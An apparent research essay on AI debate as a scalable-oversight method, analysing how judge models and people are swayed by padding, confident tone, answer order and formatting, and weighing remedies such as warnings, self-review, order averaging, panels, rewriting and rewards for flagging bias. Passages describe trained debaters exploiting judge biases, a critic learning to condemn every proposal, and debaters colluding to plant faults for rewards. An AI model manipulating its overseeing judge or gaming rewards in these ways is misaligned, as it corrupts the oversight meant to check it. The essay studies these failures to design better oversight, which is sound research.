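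A true accusation can also undermine itself. If Bob's confident accusation persuades the judge that it trusts confident statements too much, the judge has a reason to trust the accusation less. But if it dismisses the accusation, it loses that reason. The judge could ask whether it would still believe Bob if he had made the same point in one plain sentence, but it would have to predict its reaction using the same judgement that Bob has called into question.

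The usual reply is that a bias in one kind of judgement needn't affect all others. A person who sees one line in an optical illusion as longer than another can still measure both with a ruler. Likewise, a judge that overrates long arguments may still count words correctly, or follow a single line of a proof when someone points to it. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the original and trimmed text depends even less on its opinion of itself, because a developer can do this without the judge accepting that it is biased.

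This reply works only if the judge performs the check and doesn't let its first impression determine the result. In experiments on critiques of ordinary answers, some judges did this much better than others.

### Critiques as prompts to verify, and as testimony

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge recognise wrong answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. Neither the critic nor the judge was trained for the task. The measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer.

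They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. The last two columns of the table show that share.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge verified, no critic | Judge verified, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
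| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and had no measurable effect on the other two. Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to verify. The two judges that didn't benefit often treated it as testimony, summarising the critique without testing it. Their verification rates were even lower, at 16% and 25%, when they saw only the critic's opening statement, with no rebuttals.

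Both conditions held for the same three pairs and failed for the same two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis based on five pairs. The three judges that benefited also ended up within 3 points of the critic's score. A judge that believed everything the critic said would also score about the same as the critic, so the transcripts are the main evidence that these judges were checking its claims.

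Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post on *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a program that should build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and pointed out that with n = 3 and s = 3, the program goes ahead although the total can't be lower than 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

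The second case shows how checking can fail. The critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0, though it was correct for every n from 1 upwards. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks and wrote in the row for n = 0 that the program handled this case separately, though the program contained no such step. The judge then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence. A judge that invents the result of a check could do the same when Bob asks it to look for padding, so the reply about the ruler holds only for judges that can carry out the check correctly.

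General suspicion isn't a good substitute for checking, either. In the Qwen3.5-122B debates, the judge's original instructions encouraged scepticism. Elasky and colleagues found that these instructions made the judge reject many more correct answers without a matching drop in the wrong answers it accepted. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3.

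Their critics also deserved more trust than a trained critic might. They could agree with the proposer and still win, and they rarely invented objections. Most of their errors came from endorsing wrong answers. An objection was therefore some evidence against an answer even when the judge couldn't check it. By the end of the training by Kenton and colleagues, Bob rarely conceded, so the judge could learn little from the mere fact that he objected. Only a specific claim that the judge could check was still useful.

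None of these critiques concerned the judge's own biases, so applying the result to accusations of manipulation is a guess. "Alice's second paragraph repeats her first" resembles the objection with n = 3 and s = 3 because the judge can check it directly. With "Alice's confidence is misleading you," the judge has nothing to check and can only accept or reject the claim as testimony.

### What a proven accusation shows about the answer

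Even if Bob proves that Alice manipulated the judge, her answer may be right. As abramdemski argues in *How should AI debate be judged?*, catching her in a lie doesn't show that Bob's answer is correct. If both sides are arguing badly, catching one in a lie does little to help the judge choose between them. The lie may also be a mistake that doesn't affect the overall answer.

By the same arithmetic as before, a proven accusation may be only weak evidence that the accused debater is wrong. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right, and debaters pad their statements in 80% of debates when they are right and 90% when they are wrong. Proof that Alice padded lowers the judge's confidence in her answer from 50% to 47%. Proof that Bob padded too returns it to 50%. The judge should remove whatever influence the padding had and then decide on the remaining evidence, which may still favour Alice.

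A developer might prefer a harsher rule to discourage manipulation. abramdemski considers one under which a debater loses by being the first to say something the judge recognises as false. But this rule also rewards debaters for saying nothing that the judge could check. In an imagined debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, one debater states a total and refuses to break it down, because any further claim could only give the opponent something to refute. Paul Christiano replied in the same thread that, under the judging norms he proposed, a debater who justifies a claim beats one who doesn't.

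Making debaters lose whenever the judge catches them manipulating could similarly encourage them to write short statements and sound more certain, because judges can catch padding far more easily than misplaced confidence.

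## Whether judges correct for a bias after a warning or after noticing it

A judge who believes a warning that long statements have an unfair advantage still has to correct for it, without necessarily knowing how large the advantage is. A judge who corrects too much becomes biased against long statements.

### What a correction requires

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) argue that people can undo an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they are aware of it, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

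The size of the bias is probably the hardest of these to know. Suppose padding adds 0.4 to a debater's log-odds of winning, the evidence favors neither side, and only Alice pads. She wins 60% of the time. A judge who subtracts exactly 0.4 brings her back to 50%. A judge who subtracts 0.2 leaves her at 55%, and one who subtracts 0.8 brings her down to 40%, so padding now lowers her chance of winning by the same 10 points it used to add.

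If both debaters have padded equally and the judge takes the same amount off each side, errors in the size of the correction cancel out. A correction of the wrong size therefore does most harm when one debater has padded more, or when the judge has believed an accusation and corrects only the accused side.

A debater's warning makes the judge aware of a bias and may include its direction. The judge can't rely on the warning for the size of the bias, because the debater doesn't know it either and would gain by exaggerating it if the opponent relies more on the feature the bias favors.

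### People who noticed a biased style

For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University built 68 debates from four detective stories with known culprits. In each, two language models accused different suspects. In 64 of them, one side wrote in a style meant to exploit a bias, by being wordy, using jargon, relying on logical fallacies, or repeatedly returning to its first account of events to anchor the reader. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit. They earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right, which gave them some motive to resist the style.

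The styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If the two sides were otherwise equally convincing, the side using the style would win nearly 59% of the time. No single style had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness, but each used only a fraction of the participants. The researchers had also kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one of six language models towards the side using it and turned none against it. Styles might have less effect without this screening.

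After the verdict, the researchers asked whether either side had seemed biased. Only 30% of the people who had read a biased debate correctly identified the biased side. They chose that side as the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Each style appeared equally often on both sides, so people unaffected by it would choose the biased side about half the time. At first sight, people who notice a bias seem to correct for it almost perfectly.

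The same figures also fit a less encouraging explanation. The 88 people who identified the biased side were 30% of the total, so about 293 people must have judged a biased debate. The percentages then imply roughly these numbers:

| | Identified the biased side | Did not identify it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the biased side | 42 | 129 | 171 |
| Chose the other side | 46 | 76 | 122 |
| Total | 88 | 205 | 293 |

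The first two columns give the published result. Of the 88 people who called the side biased, 42 (48%) had chosen it, compared with 129 (63%) of the 205 who did not call it biased. Across the rows, 38% of the people who had rejected the biased side called it biased, compared with 25% of those who had chosen it. People may be readier to find fault with a side they have already decided against, in which case noticing the bias did not affect their verdict.

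The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid alerting participants to it, and didn't randomly assign who would notice it. Careful readers may also spot a style more often and weigh the evidence better. To test warnings, researchers would have to warn a random half of the participants before they decided.

A test of whether judges correct for a bias after a warning would also have to let someone warn them. The researchers created each biased debate by rewriting one side's arguments and leaving the opponent's turns unchanged. The opponent therefore never mentioned the style, even though an opponent gains by exposing a bias that favours the other side.

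Judges who read only one debate cannot notice some influences, such as the effect of speaking order. Participants picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The size of this effect is uncertain because each story had the same speaking order in every version, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, which may have been harder.

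Another way to help judges might be to direct them to physical evidence. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. This is another correlation, and the researchers don't claim that directing people this way would make them more accurate. But "look at the physical evidence" is easier to follow than "subtract the effect of the jargon", because the judge doesn't have to know how large that effect was.

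Courts have long relied on the harder kind of instruction, in which a trial judge tells jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. A meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (2006) found that inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it favored and that an instruction to disregard it did not reliably remove the effect, although jurors may comply better when the trial judge explains the ruling. Jurors know about the influence and usually know its direction, but they can't tell what they would have thought without the evidence. They also may not want to ignore a confession they believe to be true. That reluctance should be weaker with padding, because it gives a debate judge no information worth using.

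### Warnings in a model judge's instructions

Researchers can give the same language-model judge the same texts with and without a warning. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One did this with three judges and seven biases, with 500 test cases per bias. For some of the tests, another model rewrote wrong answers to include invented citations, confident wording or professional formatting, and rewrote right answers to be plain or hesitant.

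The ordinary prompt already asked the judge to be objective and avoid bias. The warning also named the bias, described it and told the judge to disregard it, so the comparison nearly isolates what a specific warning adds to a general one. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the warning, except for answer order, where it shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

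| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Length | 94.0 → 95.2 | 95.0 → 94.4 | 76.4 → 75.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Order of the answers | 87.4 → 85.6 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 83.7 → 86.4 |

Across seven biases and three judges, the warning helped in 13 of 21 cases, made no difference in one and did slight harm in seven. Yin and colleagues describe the improvement from warnings as consistent, but that is true only of citations. Many of the changes are too small to interpret. When the researchers ran another of their procedures several times with Claude, its score for order varied between 91.2% and 92.6%, so a change of one percentage point may be due to chance.

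The results for length are the most discouraging for a debater who hopes to warn the judge about padding. Claude and gpt-oss-120b had few errors left to correct, but Gemma was wrong in nearly a quarter of the cases, and the warning didn't help it. This is possibly because a judge can ignore an invented citation and assess the rest, while a long solution has no separate part to ignore, so the judge still has to work through it to find out whether it is right.

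Judges may be less resistant to a confident tone in a debate than the results suggest. The questions were about common misconceptions, such as whether hair keeps growing after death, and a capable judge already knows many of the answers. A judge who can't check the claims has less evidence to weigh against the tone.

A developer can also get the direction of a bias wrong when writing a warning. The warning about order described a tendency to favour the first answer and asked the judge to reconsider if it was leaning that way. But some judges, including most of the typed decision models, favour the second answer, and the warning would push them further towards it.

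An earlier experiment, in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), used one prompt to warn five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, against several biases. The judges received instructions not to follow popular opinion, trust experts without checking, give weight to the order of options or attend to irrelevant details. They then judged paired answers from Truthy-DPO, a dataset with recorded human preferences, and chemistry questions with ten options. The cues were false statements that most people, or an authority, supported a wrong answer. The table gives the judges' average accuracy.

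| Cue on a wrong answer | Test | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular opinion | Paired answers | 64% | 47% | 66% |
| Popular opinion | Chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Authority | Paired answers | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Authority | Chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% |

On average, the warning restored most or all of the accuracy lost to the cue, and it changed little where the cue had done no harm. But judges differed widely. With the authority cue in chemistry, Llama 3.3 recovered completely, from 20% to 43%, while DeepSeek-V3, which had scored 51% without the cue, rose only from 20% to 24%.

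The same prompt had almost no effect on position bias. Average accuracy changed by two points or less, whether the right answer came first or last. The prompt's advice was to "shuffle the order mentally if needed", which a judge may not be able to do. It can't reread two answers as if it had first seen them in the other order, though it can decide to ignore a professor's name.

Wang and colleagues also gave the judges five worked examples of unbiased judging. For bias toward popular opinion, the examples raised accuracy on the paired answers by 27 points, compared with 19 for the written warning. In chemistry, the same approach raised Llama's accuracy from 43% to 81% but lowered GPT-4o's from 43% to 30%. Examples about position lowered average accuracy on the paired answers by five points for both positions, so they did not shift the judges from one position to the other.

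### Reviewing a verdict after giving it

The second procedure that Yin and colleagues tested replaced the advance warning with a review after the verdict. The model read its own verdict, reasoned about whether a named bias had affected it, and decided again. This improved 20 of the 21 results. For length bias, where the warning had failed, Gemma's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

With invented citations, the warning worked better than the review. Claude began with 106 wrong verdicts out of 500. The warning corrected 62 of them and the review 28. Judging from the totals, the warning also seems to have changed three correct verdicts to wrong ones, and the review none.

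One of the review's failures shows why recognising a bad argument isn't enough to correct a verdict. The question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. One answer, worded hesitantly, was that there was no link between the vaccine and autism. The other cited the paper as having documented one. When Claude reviewed its choice of the second answer, it wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing. But it then concluded that it had chosen the answer for its relevance to the question, not for the citation, and kept the wrong verdict.

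Claude noticed the fault in the text but not that the fault had influenced its decision, and a judge has to notice the influence to correct for it. The instructions may have made this harder, because they allowed the reviewing model to report bias only when it had clear and specific evidence. A judge who hears an accusation in a debate could fail in the same way, by agreeing that Alice's citation is worthless and then finding another reason to rule for her.

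Naming the bias mattered more for some biases than for others. On length bias, Claude's accuracy was 94.0% without a review, 94.8% when it looked for "any systematic bias" without knowing which, and 98.6% when the bias was named. A list defining all seven biases, with no hint as to which applied, brought it to 97.8%. A debater who names the bias can therefore improve a good deal on a vague instruction, but perhaps very little on a developer's list that already includes that bias.

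### Procedures that don't name a bias

*Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of improving verdicts, such as scoring rubrics, step-by-step reasoning, repeated votes and swapping the order of the answers. As the paper describes them, none warns the judge about a particular bias, so the results show how much it helps to judge more carefully without such a warning.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the formatted version. But it moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. Claude went from −0.12, a slight preference for shorter answers, to +0.06, a slight preference for longer ones. GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at +0.40. The paper suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer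 as more thorough.

With so few pairs, Claude's change could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4o's is substantial. GPT-4o went from favoring the shorter answers by two verdicts to favoring the longer ones by 13.

A procedure can make one bias worse and still improve verdicts overall. Claude's agreement with human preferences on ordinary chatbot comparisons rose from 58.0% to 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and to 69.5% when the procedure also included a rubric and a swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement rose from 63.5% to 71.0% with the same combination. Agreement hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

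Swapping the answers also lowered the accuracy of all five judges on a harder test, in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.1 for GPT-4o. The procedure recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, but one answer in each pair was clearly better, so every tie was an error, and some ties replaced correct verdicts.

Such side effects matter more when the judge sets the reward in training than in a single evaluation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reducing one bias redirects training pressure towards others. If step-by-step reasoning makes a judge reward headings less and length more, debaters would learn to use fewer headings and more words.

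### Correcting too much

Several of these experiments couldn't have detected an overcorrection. In Yin and colleagues' tests of citations, tone and formatting, the cue was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that voted against every answer with a citation would have scored 100% on the citation test. The citation warning told judges not to penalise an answer for lacking citations, but not that an answer with citations might be right.

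A better test puts the cue on the right answer in half the pairs. Lukassen and colleagues did this with padding, and judges from 2026 marked down even the better answer when it was padded. They penalized an invented citation more heavily. Judges like these seem to distrust padding and citations already, and a warning might make them even harsher.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues may show overcorrection. On the paired answers, DeepSeek-V3 was right 62% of the time without a cue, 43% when told that popular opinion favoured the wrong answer, and 72% when given both that cue and the warning. Popular opinion was always wrong in this test, so a judge that had begun to vote against it would do better than one that ignored it. The warning may instead have made the judge more careful in general. Chance could also explain the result, because the same model's accuracy without any cue ranged from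 61% to 72% across the paper's tests on these pairs. Repeating the test with the warning but no cue would help distinguish these explanations.

The evidence of overcorrection is clearer when developers train a bias out of a judge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in all the reward models it examined, which are models trained to score answers. Developers had trained some of them on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and these could end up with the opposite bias, preferring short wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Bu and colleagues (2025) on two other methods of weakening the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer.

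Judges can easily overcorrect for length because it is sometimes evidence of quality. A proof that covers every case is longer than one that skips half of them, so a judge that subtracts a fixed amount for every extra word will penalise completeness as well as padding. By contrast, a judge can ignore an invented citation entirely without losing useful information. A warning is therefore safest when it is about something that never helps an honest debater.

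### When the warning comes from a debater

In this section's experiments, the researchers wrote the warning into the judge's instructions, asked the judge to review its own verdict, or gave no warning. None of the warnings came from a debater. The results show how some judges respond to a warning from a source they have no reason to doubt, which is probably the most favourable case for correcting a bias.

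A debater's warning may also come later than an instruction, which the judge receives before reading any arguments. By the time a debater warns it about padding, the judge may have read several padded statements. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, warning the judge before it formed a view worked better for citations, while having it reconsider afterwards worked better for length. If that pattern carries over to debate, a late warning about padding might do more good than an early one. But their judge reconsidered in a separate step devoted to the bias, whereas a judge in a debate would have to reconsider while the opponent argued that there was nothing to correct.

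The warning is also part of the text the judge evaluates, and it could sway the verdict for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues found that judges from the DeepSeek family moved towards the later of two answers when the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" appeared between them. A debater who urges the judge to pause and reflect might gain from sounding reflective, whether or not the judge corrects for any bias.

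Most of these tests also put the cue on only one side, so the judge can compare a padded answer with a plain one. When both debaters pad, the judge has no plain answer to compare against, and correcting for the padding can improve the verdict only by returning the judge's attention to the evidence.

The texts in these experiments were fixed, while a debater in training can adapt to a judge that has read a warning. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to decide by whether Alice's final answer was correct, which in principle makes length irrelevant. Bob still won almost every debate in the runs where he could write as much as he liked. The instruction did not name the bias, so a specific warning might have worked for longer. To find out, a developcould train debaters against two copies of the same judge, only one of which has read the warning, and compare how quickly each copy's accuracy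 falls. In a third version, Alice could give the same warning, word for word, at a random point in her statement. Comparing this version with the judge that read the warning beforehand would show how much a judge discounts a true warning because a debater gave it.

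## Ways to remove a shared bias without relying on the opponent

A developer can remove some biases without anyone convincing the judge that it has them. Bias from speaking order is the easiest to remove, because the protocol sets the order.

### Judging both orders and averaging

Both debaters write each round at the same time. The developer then makes two copies of the transcript, one with Alice's statements first and one with Bob's, and the judge reads each copy without seeing the other. The reward is the average of the two results. If the judge gives Alice a 70% chance of being right when her statements come first and 40% when they come second, the average is 55%.

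Whether 55% is the right figure depends on how much each debater gains by going first. Let f be the chance that a judge unaffected by speaking order would give Alice. Her chance rises by a points when she goes first and falls by b points when Bob does.

Alice first: f + a = 70

Alice second: f − b = 40

Average: f + (a − b)/2 = 55

If order has a constant effect, a equals b and the average is exactly f. If the effect depends on what each debater wrote, averaging leaves an error of (a − b)/2. The table shows three judges who would all give Alice 70% in one order and 40% in the other.

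| Fair chance for Alice (f) | Alice's gain from going first (a) | Bob's gain from going first (b) | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 15 | 15 | 55% | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 55% | +5 |
| 60% | 10 | 20 | 55% | −5 |

In the second row, Alice's case might be a long derivation that the judge follows only when it comes first, while Bob's is a striking objection that works almost as well in either position. The average is then 5 points too high for Alice, and the error can't be detected from the two verdicts.

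Some links between order and content don't cause this harm. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites research arguing that position bias depends on the gap in quality between two answers. If the bias depends only on the size of the gap, averaging over both orders still works, because the gap stays the same and each debater gains equally from going first.

Averaging also can't recover information the judge never used. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its preference when the order changed. In 794 of them, it chose the second text both times. Averaging turns each of those pairs into a 50% verdict, which is fair to both sides but doesn't show which is better. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Kenton and colleagues used as their judge, gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs after a swap,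 and Llama 3 8B did so on 76%. Some of those changes may be due to chance.

When the two verdicts disagree, the developer should keep the average rather than call a tie, which in the example would throw away Alice's 5-point lead. The tie rule lowered accuracy on the harder test, but *Judging the Judges* found that even with this rule, swapping raised agreement with human preferences by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on ordinary chatbot comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from about a third of comparisons to an eighth when it also used a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, so a more careful judge leaves fewer disagreements to resolve.

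Judging a debate in both orders normally doubles the number of judgments needed. A developer who already collects eight votes per debate can avoid this by taking four in each order. The debaters must also write simultaneously, so neither can answer a statement until the next round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted this limitation because earlier evidence suggested that taking turns favours the second speaker. They produced both orders of 100 debates, with three turns per debater.

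### Equal limits and a neutral style

Equal word limits address the bias toward length but reduce clarity, as described earlier. They also don't stop a debater from using capitals or sounding too certain.

Controlling the format while a debater writes can also make the solutions less accurate. In training without an opponent, Kenton and colleagues required Alice to divide her solutions into numbered steps of limited length. Her accuracy peaked lower than usual and then fell quickly. They speculate that meeting the format took effort that would otherwise have gone into the mathematics.

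A developer could instead let the debaters write freely and change the style afterwards. A simple program would first remove headings, bolding and capitals used for emphasis. A separate model would then rewrite each statement in plain prose of a set length, seeing one statement at a time and not knowing which side the developer hopes will win. After a check that the rewrites kept every number, quotation and claim, the judge would read only the rewrites.

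This addresses the effects of formatting and length, and probably much of the effect of tone and familiar writing style. *Judging the Judges* recommends making the format uniform before comparing models, because formatting swayed its judges more than order or length did, but it did not test this remedy.

The rewriting model can introduce errors. In the earlier example about trains, a helpful rewriter might correct Alice's arrival time and so repair the argument Bob was about to refute. It might also make a precise step in a proof vague, or remove a hedge that Alice had good reason to include. If both debaters claim complete certainty, a rewriter can make them sound equally calm, but it can't restore the difference in confidence that honest writing would have shown.

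Debaters in training would also adapt to the rewriter by learning to write arguments that are most persuasive after it rewrites them. The program that strips formatting is safer in this respect because no argument can influence it, but it leaves the wording unchanged.

### Another judge, or several

When debaters come from different model families, a judge from a third family removes the most obvious source of self-preference. It may still favor the side whose style is more familiar, and it has its own biases. In self-play, where one model writes both sides, using a judge from another family makes little difference.

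A panel can help more if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's average error as

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K,

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.8, three judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.15 independent judges would, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1.25.

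Real judges can come close to that limit. *SLMJury* tested all ten three-judge panels drawn from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and the panel cost three times as much.

A panel of judges can cancel out a bias only if its members lean in different directions. The five judges in *Judging the Judges* disagreed about length, and their length-bias scores average +0.18. All five favoured formatted text, with an average score of +0.53. A panel of these judges would therefore be less biased towards length than its worst member but would still heavily reward headings and bullet points. *CARE* (2026) warns that biases can compound when a developer combines many judges, and proposes modelling the shared influences instead of simply counting votes.

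Carro and colleagues found that voting helped people but not language models. After debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, individual human judges improved from 41% to 58% accuracy, and groups deciding by majority vote improved from 43% to 63%. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 51% to 54%, which could be chance, and panels of seven did not do significantly better. The researchers had instructed some of these copies to start from a false belief, so the experiment tests how well panels overcome mistaken beliefs rather than a liking for length or tone.

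### Discussion among judges

Judges on a panel could also discuss a case before deciding. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this reduces bias. It compared two designs, using four language models and 919 pairs of answers from two benchmarks.

In their debate design, a judge scores both answers and explains its scores. A critic, which is encouraged to disagree, then comments on the verdict and gives its own, and the judge may revise its scores. This continues for three rounds. The two models argue about the verdict and neither gets a reward for winning, unlike in AI debate. In the meta-judge design, several models judge independently. Another model then either selects one of their judgements or reads them all and writes a new one.

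Ma and colleagues measured four biases by changing the prompt and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the answers to test position bias, lengthened one answer to test verbosity bias, and added a claim that most people preferred one answer to test bandwagon bias. To test what they call chain-of-thought bias, they asked the judge to work through the task before seeing the answers. The table shows the average change in consistency compared with a single judge, taken from the midpoints of their confidence intervals.

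| Bias | After one round of debate | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −9.4 points | +0.1 |
| Verbosity | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Bandwagon | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Chain of thought | −11.1 | −2.0 |

Consistency fell sharply after the first round of debate and barely recovered in the next two. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, consistency after a swap fell from 82% to 72% and stayed there. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, while a meta-judge resists it. Larger pools helped, especially with position bias. When GPT-4o-mini was the meta-judge and wrote its own verdict from four judgements, consistency after a swap rose from 79% to 85% on one benchmark. Across all their tests, writing a new verdict was not significantly better than selecting an existing one.

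The conclusion about debate may be too strong. A critic told to disagree probably makes verdicts less stable in general, so consistency would fall even if the judge became no more biased. Consistency fell most when the judge reasoned first, which fits this explanation because reasoning first favours neither answer. Repeating the unchanged prompt, as Lukassen and colleagues did, would show how much of the drop is ordinary variation.

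Ma and colleagues also added a critic built with PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers can't affect it. Consistency then rose with each round. By the third round it was higher than the single judge's in three of four comparisons, but Llama 3.3 on one benchmark remained at 79%, below its 82% as a single judge. Adding the same model to a meta-judge's pool had little effect, because the meta-judge selected its verdicts less often than it would have by chance. Adding one unbiased member is therefore not enough if the model making the final decision can't identify that member.

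Discussion can also make judges conform. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude to reach a consensus, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority, and group accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed different models, however, discussion raised individual accuracy from 58% to 64%. Separate votes therefore look safer for a developer with identical judges.

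### Changing what the critic can gain

Other remedies reduce the reward for exploiting the judge's biases without changing the judge. Wells and colleagues suggest two, in response to the critic that learned to condemn every proposal.

One suggestion is to have both debaters write their final statements at the same time. This would stop the critic from agreeing at first and then attacking once the proposer has no turns left, or at least give the proposer an equal chance to make an unanswered claim. A rule against new claims in final statements would prevent these unanswered claims, if the judge can enforce it. Neither change prevents both sides from using emotive language.

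Another suggestion is a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This makes false objections risky, but someone has to decide which objections are false. If the same judge decides, the proposer can get the critic penalized by using the same confident language that worked for the critic. A critic facing a large penalty may also stay silent about a real error that it can't easily prove. A separate check would be better, such as running a program on the input that the critic says will break it.

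Wells and colleagues don't know whether such patches can make a protocol robust or whether each will just expose a subtler failure.

### Paying for confirmed flags

A developer could also reward a debater directly for exposing a bias. The debater would have to name a testable feature, such as bold text in Alice's statement, that it claims is swaying the verdict. A fresh copy of the judge would then read the transcript several times with that feature removed. The debater would earn the reward if removing the feature changed the verdict more than the verdict varies when the judge rereads the original.

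To detect a shared bias, the edit has to change one side at a time. In the earlier example, Alice has slightly better evidence and both debaters exploit the bias fully, so she wins 62% of the time. Removing the feature that triggers the bias from both statements leaves her chance at 62%, so the check misses the bias. Removing it only from hers lowers her chance to 38%, and the size of that drop shows how strongly the judge responds to the feature.

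The reward must exceed what the debater loses by flagging. In that example, a warning lowered Bob's chance of winning by 2.3 percentage points. Suppose the check confirms a true flag 80% of the time, and the developer adds the equivalent of 5 points for a confirmed flag and deducts 1 for a failed one. A true flag then gains Bob an average of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 − 2.3 = 1.5 points.

The deduction is meant to discourage false flags. If the developer checked each flag with a single rereading, some false flags would pass by luck, perhaps 9% with a judge as changeable as Qwen3.8-27B, so a debater with no useful evidence left would flag something in every debate if there were no deduction. The deduction makes a false flag lose 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 5 = 0.46 points on average. Debaters might still repeat a true flag in every debate, so the developer may want to reward only new discoveries.

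If the reward for flagging a fault comes from outside the game, the debaters' rewards no longer add to a constant, and they can gain by colluding. If they share the extra reward, Alice can write in bold so that Bob can flag it, and both gain. Even without sharing, they could take turns planting faults for each other to flag. Kenton and colleagues rewarded each turn only for its own role, which weakens the motive for such favours but may not remove it.

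Deducting the bonus for flagging a bias from the opponent's reward would keep the game constant-sum. If both debaters had exploited the bias, each would gain by flagging the other, and the transfers would cancel out while the developer learned about the bias. A large enough transfer could also deter exploitation. In the example, exploiting the bias raises Bob's chance of winning by 20 to 24 points, depending on what Alice does, so if a check catches him half the time, the transfer would have to exceed 48 points to deter him. At that size, the outcome might depend more on the style check than on the evidence, and a debater could lose for writing a refutation that needed to be long.

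A third model with no stake in the verdict could flag the shared bias instead of the opponent. It would give up no evidence by doing so, and the debaters' game would stay constant-sum. The developer would have to train it separately, since a model that also played Alice or Bob could learn to plant faults for itself to find. The third model might also miss the same faults that the judge misses.

None of these rewards helps with a bias that no check can isolate. A check must remove the suspected influence while keeping the evidence. A developer can delete bold text, but no simple edit separates an argument from a false belief that makes it sound plausible to the judge. People can't be relied on to identify the bias instead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, only 13 of 194 explanations of verdicts on biased debates alluded to a bias, and eight of those 13 judges had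 still chosen the side it favoured.

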